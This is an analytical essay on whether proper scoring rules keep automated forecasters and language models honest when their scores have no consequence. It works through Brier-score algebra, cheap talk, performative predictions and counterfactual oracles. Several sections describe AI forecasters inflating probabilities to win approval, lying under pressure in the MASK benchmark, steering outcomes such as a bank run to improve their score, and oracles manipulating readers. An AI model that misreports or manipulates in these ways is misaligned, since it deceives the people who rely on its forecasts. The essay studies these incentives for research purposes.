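# Do proper scoring rules make automated forecasters honest when nothing depends on the score?

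## Proper scores and what it means for a score to have no consequence

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened, and that gives the highest expected grade to a forecaster who reports what it believes. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to check rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to distort them. Researchers now use the same formulas to grade and train AI systems that forecast events. The usual argument that these rules encourage honesty assumes that the forecaster gains something from a good score. But an automated forecaster can publish probabilities that a script scores once the events resolve, without anyone, including the developer, using the result. The usual argument doesn't settle whether the rule gives that forecaster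 a reason to be honest.

### The price of a lie under the Brier score

A forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports a probability r, which may differ from p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of r and y. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can calculate the expected score of any report by weighting its two possible scores by p and 1 − p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

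Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a friend, Skylar, whose score is the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. Skylar believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims that sun is certain, so she does better by lying.

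The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error. Brier's original version is a penalty between 0 and 2, but for a single yes-or-no event, 1 − (r − y)² is easier to work with. It gives a perfect forecast 1 and the worst possible forecast 0. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.6 and reports 0.6, it gets 0.84 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it reports 0.8 instead, the two scores are 0.96 and 0.36, and the expected score is 0.72. Misreporting lowers the expected score by 0.04, the square of the distance between 0.6 and 0.8.

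The same holds for any belief and any report. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, derive the general form, which in this notation is:

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the event. The report affects only (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Because the difference is squared, small lies add very little to the expected penalty. If the forecaster believes 0.6, reporting 0.65 adds 0.0025, a sixteenth of what reporting 0.8 would add.

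Neyman points out that a proper score stays proper if one multiplies it by a positive number or adds a constant. At $100 a point, the lie in the example costs $4. But multiplying the score by zero gives every report the same expected score. Many authors would still call such a rule proper, since no report beats the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, since dishonest reports do just as well. A forecaster that gets nothing from its score, and does not care about the score for its own sake, is in effect scored by that rule, whatever formula the script uses.

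A proper score is still useful for evaluating forecasts when nothing depends on it. Gneiting and Raftery treat encouraging honesty and evaluating forecasts as separate roles of a score. Bröcker and Smith base their argument entirely on evaluation. They object that an improper score can rank a worse forecast above the distribution that generated the outcomes, which is a defect even if no forecaster responds to the score. Earlier writers focused more on incentives. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes how the literature of the 1960s and 1970s treated the score as a reward system for human experts. By Bröcker and Smith's account, the statistician I. J. Good had gone further in 1952 and suggested that the funding of the UK Met Office should vary with its score. Evaluation requires only forecasts and outcomes, but encouraging honesty also requires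 a premise that Wu (2025) states explicitly in *Trustworthy AI*: the incentive applies to a rational agent, meaning one that maximises its expected score.

### Honest, accurate, calibrated

A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's own belief, and accurate if it is close to what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies over many forecasts, for example if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In meteorology, Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) similarly distinguishes consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgment), quality (it matches the observations) and value (it benefits the people who use it).

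Honesty here means Murphy's consistency, which outsiders can rarely check. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) measured the quality of 590 days of Oklahoma City temperature forecasts in several ways. They could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments.

Good calibration does not show that a forecaster is honest. In a small example of Brier's, rain fell on three days out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but had no skill, and would have scored 0.79 on the scale above, against about 0.9 for the forecasts in the example. A forecaster who knew more might correctly believe that the chance of rain was 0.6 on half of the days and 0 on the other half, but still report 0.3 every day. It would also be calibrated, though every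 report would be a lie and would lower its expected score by 0.09. An outsider who sees only the forecasts and the weather cannot tell this forecaster from an honest one who knows only the base rate.

Grading calibration directly can even favour dishonest forecasts. Wu's thesis shows that previously known calibration measures were not truthful, using two events with true probabilities of 25% and 75%. A forecaster who reports 50% for both can expect a lower calibration error than one who reports the true probabilities. The common measure groups equal forecasts together and compares each group's forecast with its observed frequency. Under this measure, the expected error is 0.1875 for the 50% forecasts and 0.375 for the honest ones.

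Forecasters can also make errors without being dishonest. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, makes a related distinction between an information gap, where the agent has not found everything that was available, and a reporting gap, where its forecast departs from what the material it found supports. Even the reporting gap does not measure dishonesty, because an agent can misread its material and then faithfully report its mistaken belief.

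Writers on language models often use "honesty" more broadly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several definitions, one of which covers truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. Under that definition, a model that becomes better calibrated also becomes more honest, so the definition alone would settle the question about scoring rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that is more useful here. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. By analogy, a probability forecast is honest if r = p.

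Friedl and colleagues also prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead have learned to give the answers its evaluator would mark as true, which looks the same as honesty during training. Forecasts of public events are an easier case because the outcome eventually becomes known, although what the agent believed does not.

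### Stand-ins for a model's belief

Measuring honesty in a language model therefore requires a belief proxy, something measurable that stands in for the belief. The simplest proxy is what the model says when it is under no pressure to say something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt that creates a motive to make a false statement. They separately ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. They record no belief if the neutral answers are inconsistent, and a lie if the answers are consistent but the statement under pressure contradicts them. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

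This proxy works only if the pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes, which is why Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed new evidence. The neutral answer must also be sincere, which is harder to ensure when the answer is a probability. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Such a model would distort its neutral and scored reports alike, so comparing them would not reveal the distortion.

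Decisions offer some check on this. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability contains everything relevant that the model knows, also knowing the decision should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. The test assumes that an agent acts at least roughly on its beliefs and that its preferences do not shift from case to case. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an agent that picks both its probability and its action at random would also pass. Yamin and colleagues did not try to elicit honest probabilities with a scoring rule. Studies with people can assume that more money is better, but they find it hard to justify any such assumption for a language model or to offer one a credible incentive in a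 simulation.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models report under a proper scoring rule with beliefs inferred from threshold decisions, in which a model should act only if the event is at least as likely as some cut-off. The cut-off at which the model switches from acting to not acting gives its belief. This method suits the Brier score because squared error is a weighted total of the losses from such decisions at every cut-off between 0 and 1. A forecaster that believes 0.6 but reports 0.8 would act at cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.8, where its belief implies it should not, and the expected losses over that range add up to the same 0.04. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash switched cleanly in at least 95% of cases, and their reported and inferred beliefs agreed more closely than those of Llama 4 or Qwen 3.6.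 Such agreement is evidence of coherence, but it would not reveal a model that shifted both its reports and its decisions away from its beliefs by the same amount.

Other proxies use quantities the model does not state in words. One is the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Yamin and colleagues warn that a probe needs labelled examples, so some of what it detects may come from the labels rather than the model's belief. Another proxy is the probability the model assigns to the statement "my answer is correct". This needs no labels, but it assumes that whatever distorts the model's ordinary reports does not also distort this probability.

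### Where a score can have a consequence

Three links can run from a published and scored forecast to something the agent might care about:

- A reader acts on the forecast.
- A reader acts on the score, for example by hiring the forecaster with the best record.
- The score comes back to the agent, as payment, penalty or training.

When a score has no consequence, people may still act on the forecast, but nobody acts on the score, and it is never fed back to the agent.

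The remaining link can be enough to make lying attractive. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the probability of rain is too high, and a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall the mayor would otherwise rent. If the mayor's threshold is 0.7 and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.8 moves the ceremony indoors. If the forecaster's pay depends on the Brier score, the lie worsens the expected score by 0.04, and the family's gain may or may not exceed the lost pay. If nothing depends on the score, the forecaster loses no pay by lying and the family still gains. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI agents between pure elicitation, where honesty is optimal, and reports that must also win approval.

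Readers who act on a forecast can also make its score misleading. If a forecast says that a pump will fail, the owner may repair the pump, and the forecast then scores badly because the repair prevented the failure. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) formalizes this as a condition for proper scoring: the report must not change the distribution of the outcome used to score it. The mayor's case meets this condition, since moving a ceremony indoors does not affect the rain.

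Removing every consequence of a score is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent posts its forecasts to a public log, with a Brier score beside each, and nobody has the power to pay, fine, replace or retrain it. The scores have no consequences only if readers ignore them too. If readers give more weight to forecasters with good records, and the agent benefits from being believed, a bad score still hurts it.

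A leaderboard that decides who gets a contract is even further from the pure case, since the score matters there, though not quite in the way the theory of proper scores assumes. A contract for first place rewards the chance of coming first, not the expected score, so a forecaster who is behind may do best with an extreme report. The choice of what to display also matters, because skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. For the Brier skill score, at least, hedging helps less as the number of independent forecasts grows, and the benefit eventually becomes negligible.

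A log of forecasts may sit unused until a developer wants training data. *AlphaBet* presents proper scores as a training signal as well as a way to evaluate forecasts, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses them in reinforcement learning to improve a model's stated confidence. Once a developer trains on the logged forecasts and outcomes in this way, the score affects the agent or its successor, even if nobody planned this when the agent made the forecasts. Using the log to choose which of two versions to keep is a cruder way of doing the same thing. Training changes a model whether or not the model foresaw it, but an agent that wrongly expects retraining may report as if the score counted.

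So "no consequence" has to cover both what people will do with the scores and what the agent expects them to do. Few developers are likely to promise never to look at their own system's scores, so working systems that fully meet the condition are probably rare. Even a system that meets it may have learned to forecast under a proper score. If it still reports its beliefs after the score has stopped mattering, its honesty comes from that earlier training, and the present scoring may add nothing.

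The evidence therefore has to compare reports made with no score, with a score that has no consequences, and with a score that has them. Scoring has an effect of its own if reports move towards the belief proxy once a score is announced, even when nothing depends on it. If they move only when something depends on the score, the change is due to the consequence.

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model plays a game in which it states how likely it is that another player's report is true. The experimenters either leave that number unscored, score it with the Brier formula without ever revealing whether the report was true, or score it and reveal the truth after each round. When scored without feedback, a smaller OpenAI model answered 0.5 in all twelve rounds. That answer guarantees a score of 0.75 whatever the truth is, but an honest player with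 no idea would also give it, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the model was being honest or securing the guaranteed score. Revealing the truth gives the model both information about the other player and feedback on its own forecasts, and either could change what it reports next. To isolate the effect of the score, an experiment would have to hold that information fixed and vary only what depends on the score.

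## Theory of a score that carries no weight

A forecaster may care about its score and also about other things that its report brings. A simple model adds the two:

payoff = w × score + side benefit

The score weight w is what one point of Brier score is worth to the agent. It may come from pay, training or the agent's own wish to be accurate. The side benefit is anything the agent gains from the report itself rather than its accuracy, such as approval for a plan. Boutilier introduced payoffs of this kind with an example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall.

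If there is no side benefit, reporting r instead of the belief p lowers the forecaster's expected payoff by w(r − p)². When w is positive, however small, reporting p is the only optimal choice. When w = 0, every report is equally good, so the rule gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest.

In theory, the incentive to report honestly disappears only when the weight w is exactly zero, but in practice it fades before that. At w = 0.001, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected payoff by 0.00004, and almost any convenience, such as rounding or copying yesterday's number, would outweigh that.

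The model also assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral agent may not be proper for a risk-averse one. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 0.6 probability, is paid its Brier score in dollars, and has utility equal to the square root of the payment, it does best to report about 0.575, because a report closer to 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Paying the square of the score would make honest reporting optimal again, but the designer would have to know how the forecaster values money.

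### A benefit that grows with the report

Suppose the agent gains more the higher its report is, whatever happens afterwards. A consultant whose clients spend more when it sounds confident is in this position. If the benefit is b × r, the agent chooses r to maximise

b × r − w(r − p)²

The slope of this expression is b − 2w(r − p). Setting it to zero gives

best report = p + b/(2w)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With a belief of 0.6 and b = 0.1, the best report depends on the weight as follows. An honest report would have an expected score of 0.76.

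| Score weight w | Best report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.7575 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The formula does not apply at w = 0, where it would divide by zero. Only b × r remains in that case, so the best report is 1. The agent already reports 1 once w has fallen to 0.125.

No positive weight on the score makes the forecaster completely honest here, because the Brier penalty barely rises for small exaggerations. If w is the weight and b is the benefit per unit of exaggeration, exaggerating by 0.01 adds 0.0001 × w to the penalty and 0.01 × b to the benefit. However large w is, the benefit of a small enough exaggeration outweighs the penalty.

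The exaggeration need not mislead a reader who knows b and w. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that under the Brier score a linear side benefit shifts every report by the same amount, so such a reader can subtract it. At w = 1 every report is 0.05 too high, and a reader who sees 0.65 can work out that the agent believes 0.6. This correction fails once reports reach the maximum of 1. At w = 0.25, all agents with beliefs of 0.8 or more report 1, so the reader cannot tell them apart. At w = 0.05 or below, every agent reports 1 and the reader learns nothing. Reports may therefore still be informative when the weight is too small to keep the agent honest.

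### A prize for reaching a threshold

Many decisions depend only on whether a forecast reaches some threshold. Suppose the agent wins a prize worth B if it reports at least t, and its belief falls short of t by d. The cheapest lie that wins the prize is to report exactly t, at a cost of w × d². Lying pays when

B > w × d²

In the mayor's case the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, so d = 0.1. The forecaster lies for any prize above 0.01 at w = 1, and for any prize above 0.0025 at w = 0.25. At w = 0 any prize is enough, whatever the size of the lie, so a forecaster who thinks rain is almost impossible has the same reason to report 0.7 as one who puts the chance at 0.69.

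A positive weight also makes exaggerated reports cluster at the threshold. With a prize of 0.09 and a weight of 1, every agent whose belief is less than 0.3 below the threshold reports exactly the threshold, because exaggerating further would lower its expected score and win nothing. At zero weight an agent has no reason to stop there, so the absence of a cluster does not show that the agents are honest.

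Lovén and Tarkoma show that a reader who knows how much agents value approval and how much weight they give their score can offset their lying by raising the approval threshold. Suppose a reader wants to approve plans with at least a 40% chance of success, and each agent values approval at 0.09 and gives its score a weight of w = 1. If the reader approves every report of 0.4 or more, agents with beliefs as low as 0.1 will claim 0.4. If the reader requires 0.7 instead, an agent who believes 0.4 is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Agents with higher beliefs report at least 0.7, and agents with lower beliefs report honestly and go without approval. The reader then approves exactly the right plans, even though every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 has lied.

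The reader has to set the bar √(B/w) above the standard it wants. In this example, that margin is 0.3 at w = 1. At w = 0.25 it is 0.6, which puts the bar at 1, and below that weight no bar is high enough. At w = 0.1, every agent with a belief above about 0.05 would claim certainty to win approval, and at w = 0 every agent would.

A harsher scoring rule solves this as long as the agent gives its score some positive weight. The logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, is infinitely bad for a forecaster who rules out something that then occurs. Lovén and Tarkoma find that under this score a high enough bar exists for every prize. The rule doesn't help at zero weight, because an agent that doesn't care about its score has no reason to avoid an infinitely bad one.

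### The general lemma and what it assumes

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, by Lovén and colleagues, covers both cases with one model. An agent proposes an action and reports the probability that it will succeed. A supervisor approves the action with a probability q(r) that depends on the report, and the agent receives a task reward R if the supervisor approves. With a as the weight on approval, the paper's lemma for the Brier score is approximately:

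best report = p + a × R × q′(p) / (2w)

Here q′(p) is how steeply the chance of approval rises around the agent's belief. The product a × R × q′(p) takes the place of b in the earlier formula. If the supervisor uses a sharp threshold instead, the lemma gives the same condition as above, with a × R as the prize.

For other proper scores, the score's curvature replaces the 2 in the formula. Curvature measures how quickly the penalty steepens as the report moves away from the belief. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), so agents with beliefs near 0.5 exaggerate most. If a × R × q′(p) is a tenth of w, the exaggeration is about 0.025 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.009 at a belief of 0.9. A strictly proper score can have no curvature at some beliefs, and there it does little to discourage exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues give an example in which a side benefit with a slope of one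 thousandth of w would move the report about 0.044 away from a belief of 0.5, compared with 0.0005 under the Brier score.

The lemma assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success and the supervisor does not, that the supervisor commits to the approval rule in advance, and that the agent maximises its payoff. The approximate formula also requires the chance of approval to change smoothly near p, the side benefit to be small compared with w, and the belief to be far enough below 1 that the report does not reach 1. Both assume that w is positive, so the lemma covers zero weight only as a limit, but the linear and threshold examples show directly what happens there.

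The same paper also shows that adding a smooth function of the report to a strictly proper score keeps the total strictly proper only if that function is constant. So any side benefit that varies smoothly with the report, however small, gives some agents a reason to misreport. A supervisor who ignores the reports avoids creating such a benefit but also gets no use from them.

Lovén and colleagues argue that training that rewards both accuracy and approval favours inflated reports whether or not a language model represents its own belief, so the model need not calculate p and then decide how much to add. When they selected a model's answers by this combined payoff, the reports were inflated, as they predicted. The same argument applies to a score with no weight. If the score plays no part in training, training on the side benefit pushes reports upwards and nothing pushes them back.

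Readers would struggle to detect a small inflation from the outcomes, because the number of forecasts they need grows with the inverse square of the inflation. By the paper's bound, about 150 forecasts are enough to detect an inflation of 0.2 with a 5% chance of error in either direction, but an inflation of 0.05 takes about 2,400. If the agent's score has no consequences, detecting the inflation changes what readers believe but not what the agent gains.

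Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever it gains from the decision its report leads to, so that only the score is left. The mayor would need to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster, and would need a payment from which to deduct it. Lovén and colleagues suggest having one component choose the action and a separate critic, which has the same information but has learned only from the score, state the probability. The critic gains nothing from approval, but it is honest because the score counts in its training. If an agent gives the score no weight, removing the side benefit leaves it with no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

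### Unscored forecasts as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does the sender no direct harm and the receiver cannot verify it before acting. A forecast whose score carries no weight is cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and whose interests differ from the receiver's. They found that in every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.

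In the standard example of an unscored forecast, the agent's belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants to act on a number as close as possible to that belief, the agent wants the reader to act on a number 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the number used and the number it wants. The agent can credibly convey only whether its belief is below or above 0.3, and the reader then acts on 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. An agent that believes exactly 0.3 wants the reader to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Every other agent prefers the message that matches its belief, so none gains by lying about the interval.

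If the agent wants the reader to act on a number just 0.01 higher than its belief, it can tell the reader which of up to seven intervals contains that belief, but if it wants a number 0.25 higher, it can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that communication becomes more informative as the agent's and reader's preferences become more similar. When they want the same thing, the agent can reveal its belief exactly, without any score.

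The consultant who always gains from a higher number is a harder case. Even in the 0.1 example, an agent with a low belief does not want the reader to act on 0.65, so its low message is credible. But every consultant, whatever their belief, would send the message that raised the reader's number most, so the reader would learn nothing from it.

A report can be informative without being honest. In the 0.1 example, an agent who believes 0.4 might report 0.65. A reader who understands the code would not be misled, but the report does not equal the belief. Even with identical interests, the agent and the reader could agree that 0.2 means 0.8. Ordinary language makes the honest code the obvious choice, but the payoffs do not favor it over other equally informative codes.

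Cheap talk also always has an equilibrium in which the reader ignores every message and the agent, knowing this, says anything. A small positive weight on the score rules this equilibrium out, because an agent whose forecast nobody acts on gains nothing by distorting it and so reports its belief. The reader then has a reason to pay attention, which may give the agent a reason to exaggerate, but exaggerating now lowers its expected score. This is why Lovén and Tarkoma place scored reports between cheap talk and disclosures that the reader can verify.

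### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the forecast has affected what readers do but not whether the event happens. If it affects the event too, a proper score can give the forecaster a reason to lie. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasters who know how their reports will change the outcome. They count a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

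Suppose that a forecaster's report of r makes the probability of the event 0.3 + 0.5r. A report of 0.6 makes the probability 0.6, so it is honest, and its expected Brier score is 0.76, where higher is better. A report of 1 makes the probability 0.8, so it is wrong by 0.2, but its expected score is 0.80, because an event with a probability of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.6. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by claiming certainty. The distortion is smaller when the report has less influence. If the probability is 0.48 + 0.2r, the only honest report is again 0.6, but the report with the best expected score is about 0.633, when the forecaster believes the probability is about 0.607.

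Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. An alarming forecast leads readers to withdraw their money. In the formula they choose for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are honest forecasts, because each matches the probability it produces. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.1 has an expected score of 0.91. Forecasting a certain run makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected score of about 0.95, the highest possible. A forecaster that only maximizes its score would therefore exaggerate and help cause a run, even though an honest forecast of 0.1 would leave the bank fairly safe.

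Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the only honest report does not score best, even when the forecast has limited influence. They also prove that if the way reports affect outcomes varies smoothly and randomly, the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For events with two possible outcomes and bounded influence, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small, but no score can do this with three or more outcomes. Some learning procedures that treat the latest outcomes as fixed data, such as repeatedly refitting the forecaster to what happened after its last forecasts, do produce honest or nearly honest reports. A forecaster that learns this way adjusts to its influence on outcomes without using that influence to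 raise its score.

This distortion does not grow as the score's weight, w, falls. If there is no side benefit, w multiplies the whole payoff, so the best report is the same at a weight of 0.001 as at 1,000. At exactly zero, the score gives the forecaster no reason to cause a bank run. In this one respect, a score with no weight is safer than a score with a little, although a forecaster that has bet on the bank's failure could still cause a run in order to profit.

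A related problem arises when an expert both recommends an action and predicts its outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert whose payment is the Brier score of that prediction. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. In the paper's version of the score, an honest prediction earns 1 for the bad action but only 0.25 on average for the best one. The expert therefore predicts honestly but recommends the bad action, because its outcome is easy to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no payment rule can strictly encourage honesty about the full range of outcomes while still encouraging the expert to recommend the best action. They propose instead giving or selling the expert a share in the project, so that the expert wants what the decision maker wants.

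### An oracle whose unread answers count

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for doing so. Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.

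Because the oracle is rewarded only for answers nobody reads, it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It cannot raise its reward by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains in causal terms that the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence it.

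Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its ordinary profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with an ordinary profit of 6, a published prediction of 6 produced a profit of 7.8, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones, where its predictions were still honest estimates of what a company would make if nobody saw them.

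For warnings, it is often right to ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. If an oracle asked in this way predicts that a pump will fail, the owner can repair the pump without lowering the oracle's score.

The counterfactual oracle is in a sense the opposite of a forecaster whose published forecasts are scored without consequence, because the oracle's score counts only when its forecast is erased and nobody uses it. The oracle does not know in advance whether an erasure will happen, so its score weight is positive. If erasures happen 1% of the time, w is 0.01. With no side benefit, this is enough to make an honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it the oracle's only best report. If nobody built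 the automatic scorer, w would be zero and the oracle could answer anything.

The design also relies on the oracle gaining nothing when people read its answer. If it gained a side benefit of 0.001 × r from being read, and answers were erased 1% of the time, its best report would shift by about 0.05. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by assuming that the oracle maximizes only its reward, which it doesn't receive for answers that people see. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

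### Accuracy as something worth having

In the model, w need not come from outside the agent. An agent that values accuracy for its own sake has a positive score weight even if no one else looks at the score. Philosophers have defended a similar view about belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses under the name credal veritism. Roughly, it holds that accuracy is what makes degrees of belief, or credences, good.

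Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) uses this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 0.50 either way. Joyce argues that credences that break the laws of probability always have an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible case. Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006) applies similar reasoning to learning. It compares rules for responding to evidence by their expected accuracy and shows that the standard Bayesian rule has the highest. Both arguments rely on the value of accurate beliefs, not on money or bets.

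They also depend on how one measures accuracy. In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007), Gibbard objects that caring about truth does not by itself select a proper score. A person who cares about truth wants a higher credence in a claim if it is true and a lower one if it is false, and many improper measures also satisfy this. For example, one could measure inaccuracy by the plain distance between credence and truth. Someone with a credence of 0.6 would then expect an accuracy of 0.52 from keeping it and 0.60 from becoming certain. If one raises the distance to the power 1.5 instead, the credence that person expects to be most accurate is about 0.69, and with the power 3 it is about 0.55. All of these measures favor being closer to the truth, but only the power 2 leaves the person preferring to stay at 0.6.

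Gibbard argues that credences matter because they guide action. People use them to make choices without knowing in advance which choices they will face. Levinstein develops this argument in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017). One can rate a credence by the average value of the decisions it would lead to across the choices a person might face. The statistician Mark Schervish proved that, under natural assumptions, this average is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the special case in which every cut-off for acting counts equally. On this account, credences of 0.6 are worth keeping because they guide action well, and a concern for truth alone does not explain their value.

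Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) replies in defence of accuracy by appealing to evidence. If someone knows only that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, a credence of 0.6 is clearly right, and a measure that gave certainty a better expected score would be a bad measure of accuracy. This argument is persuasive, but it adds a premise about which credences the evidence supports, so it partly concedes Gibbard's point that a concern for truth is not enough. Other defenders set conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two sets of conditions that single out the Brier score, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia.

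The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that such conditions follow from the idea of accuracy. In *Scoring rules* he points out that the original proof from accuracy to probability fails if the power in the Brier score changes from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99. The change has little practical effect, since someone who believes 0.6 would then prefer about 0.599 or 0.601. But the proof's failure supports Gibbard's claim, because loving the truth seems to give no reason to choose 2 over 2.01.

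In *Aiming at Truth over Time*, Gibbard replied to two other responses, Swanson's *A Note on Gibbard's Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007) and Arntzenius's *Rationality and Self-Confidence*. Considering accuracy over time changes the example with plain distance. Suppose the person who believes 0.6 will learn the truth tomorrow. If they keep that credence, their expected accuracy is 0.52 today and 1 tomorrow. If they become certain today, it is 0.60 on both days, because someone who is already certain cannot learn by Bayesian updating that they were wrong. Someone who cares about accuracy on both days therefore has reason to keep the credence for now. This does not rule out becoming certain after the last piece of evidence has arrived, so the measure is still improper.

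### From accurate belief to honest report

Even if Joyce is right, his argument is about what an agent should believe, not what it should report. If an agent believes an event has a 0.6 probability, publishing 0.8 doesn't make that belief less accurate. Gibbard's argument has the same limit. The agent acts on its beliefs, not its published forecasts, so it can have well-calibrated credences for its own use and give others whatever numbers suit it.

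Even when a proper score counts, aiming for a good score can conflict with honesty. Norton observes that the Brier score rewards people with incoherent credences for lying about them. Someone who gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain would be certain to get a better score by reporting 0.5 for each. If a language model's probabilities for an event and its opposite were inconsistent, aiming for a good score would likewise lead it to misreport them. The usual proof that honesty is best assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are coherent probabilities.

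An agent has a reason to report honestly if it values the accuracy of what it publishes, which the model represents as a positive w. This reason holds only if the agent measures accuracy by something close to a proper score, so Gibbard's problem also arises for reports. An agent that wanted to minimise the absolute difference between its forecasts and the outcomes would publish 1 whenever it believed more than 0.5, even with no side benefit. An agent might also use its log as a memory. If it later relies on the published number after forgetting its original belief, a false report will mislead it, so the argument from action applies to reports as well.

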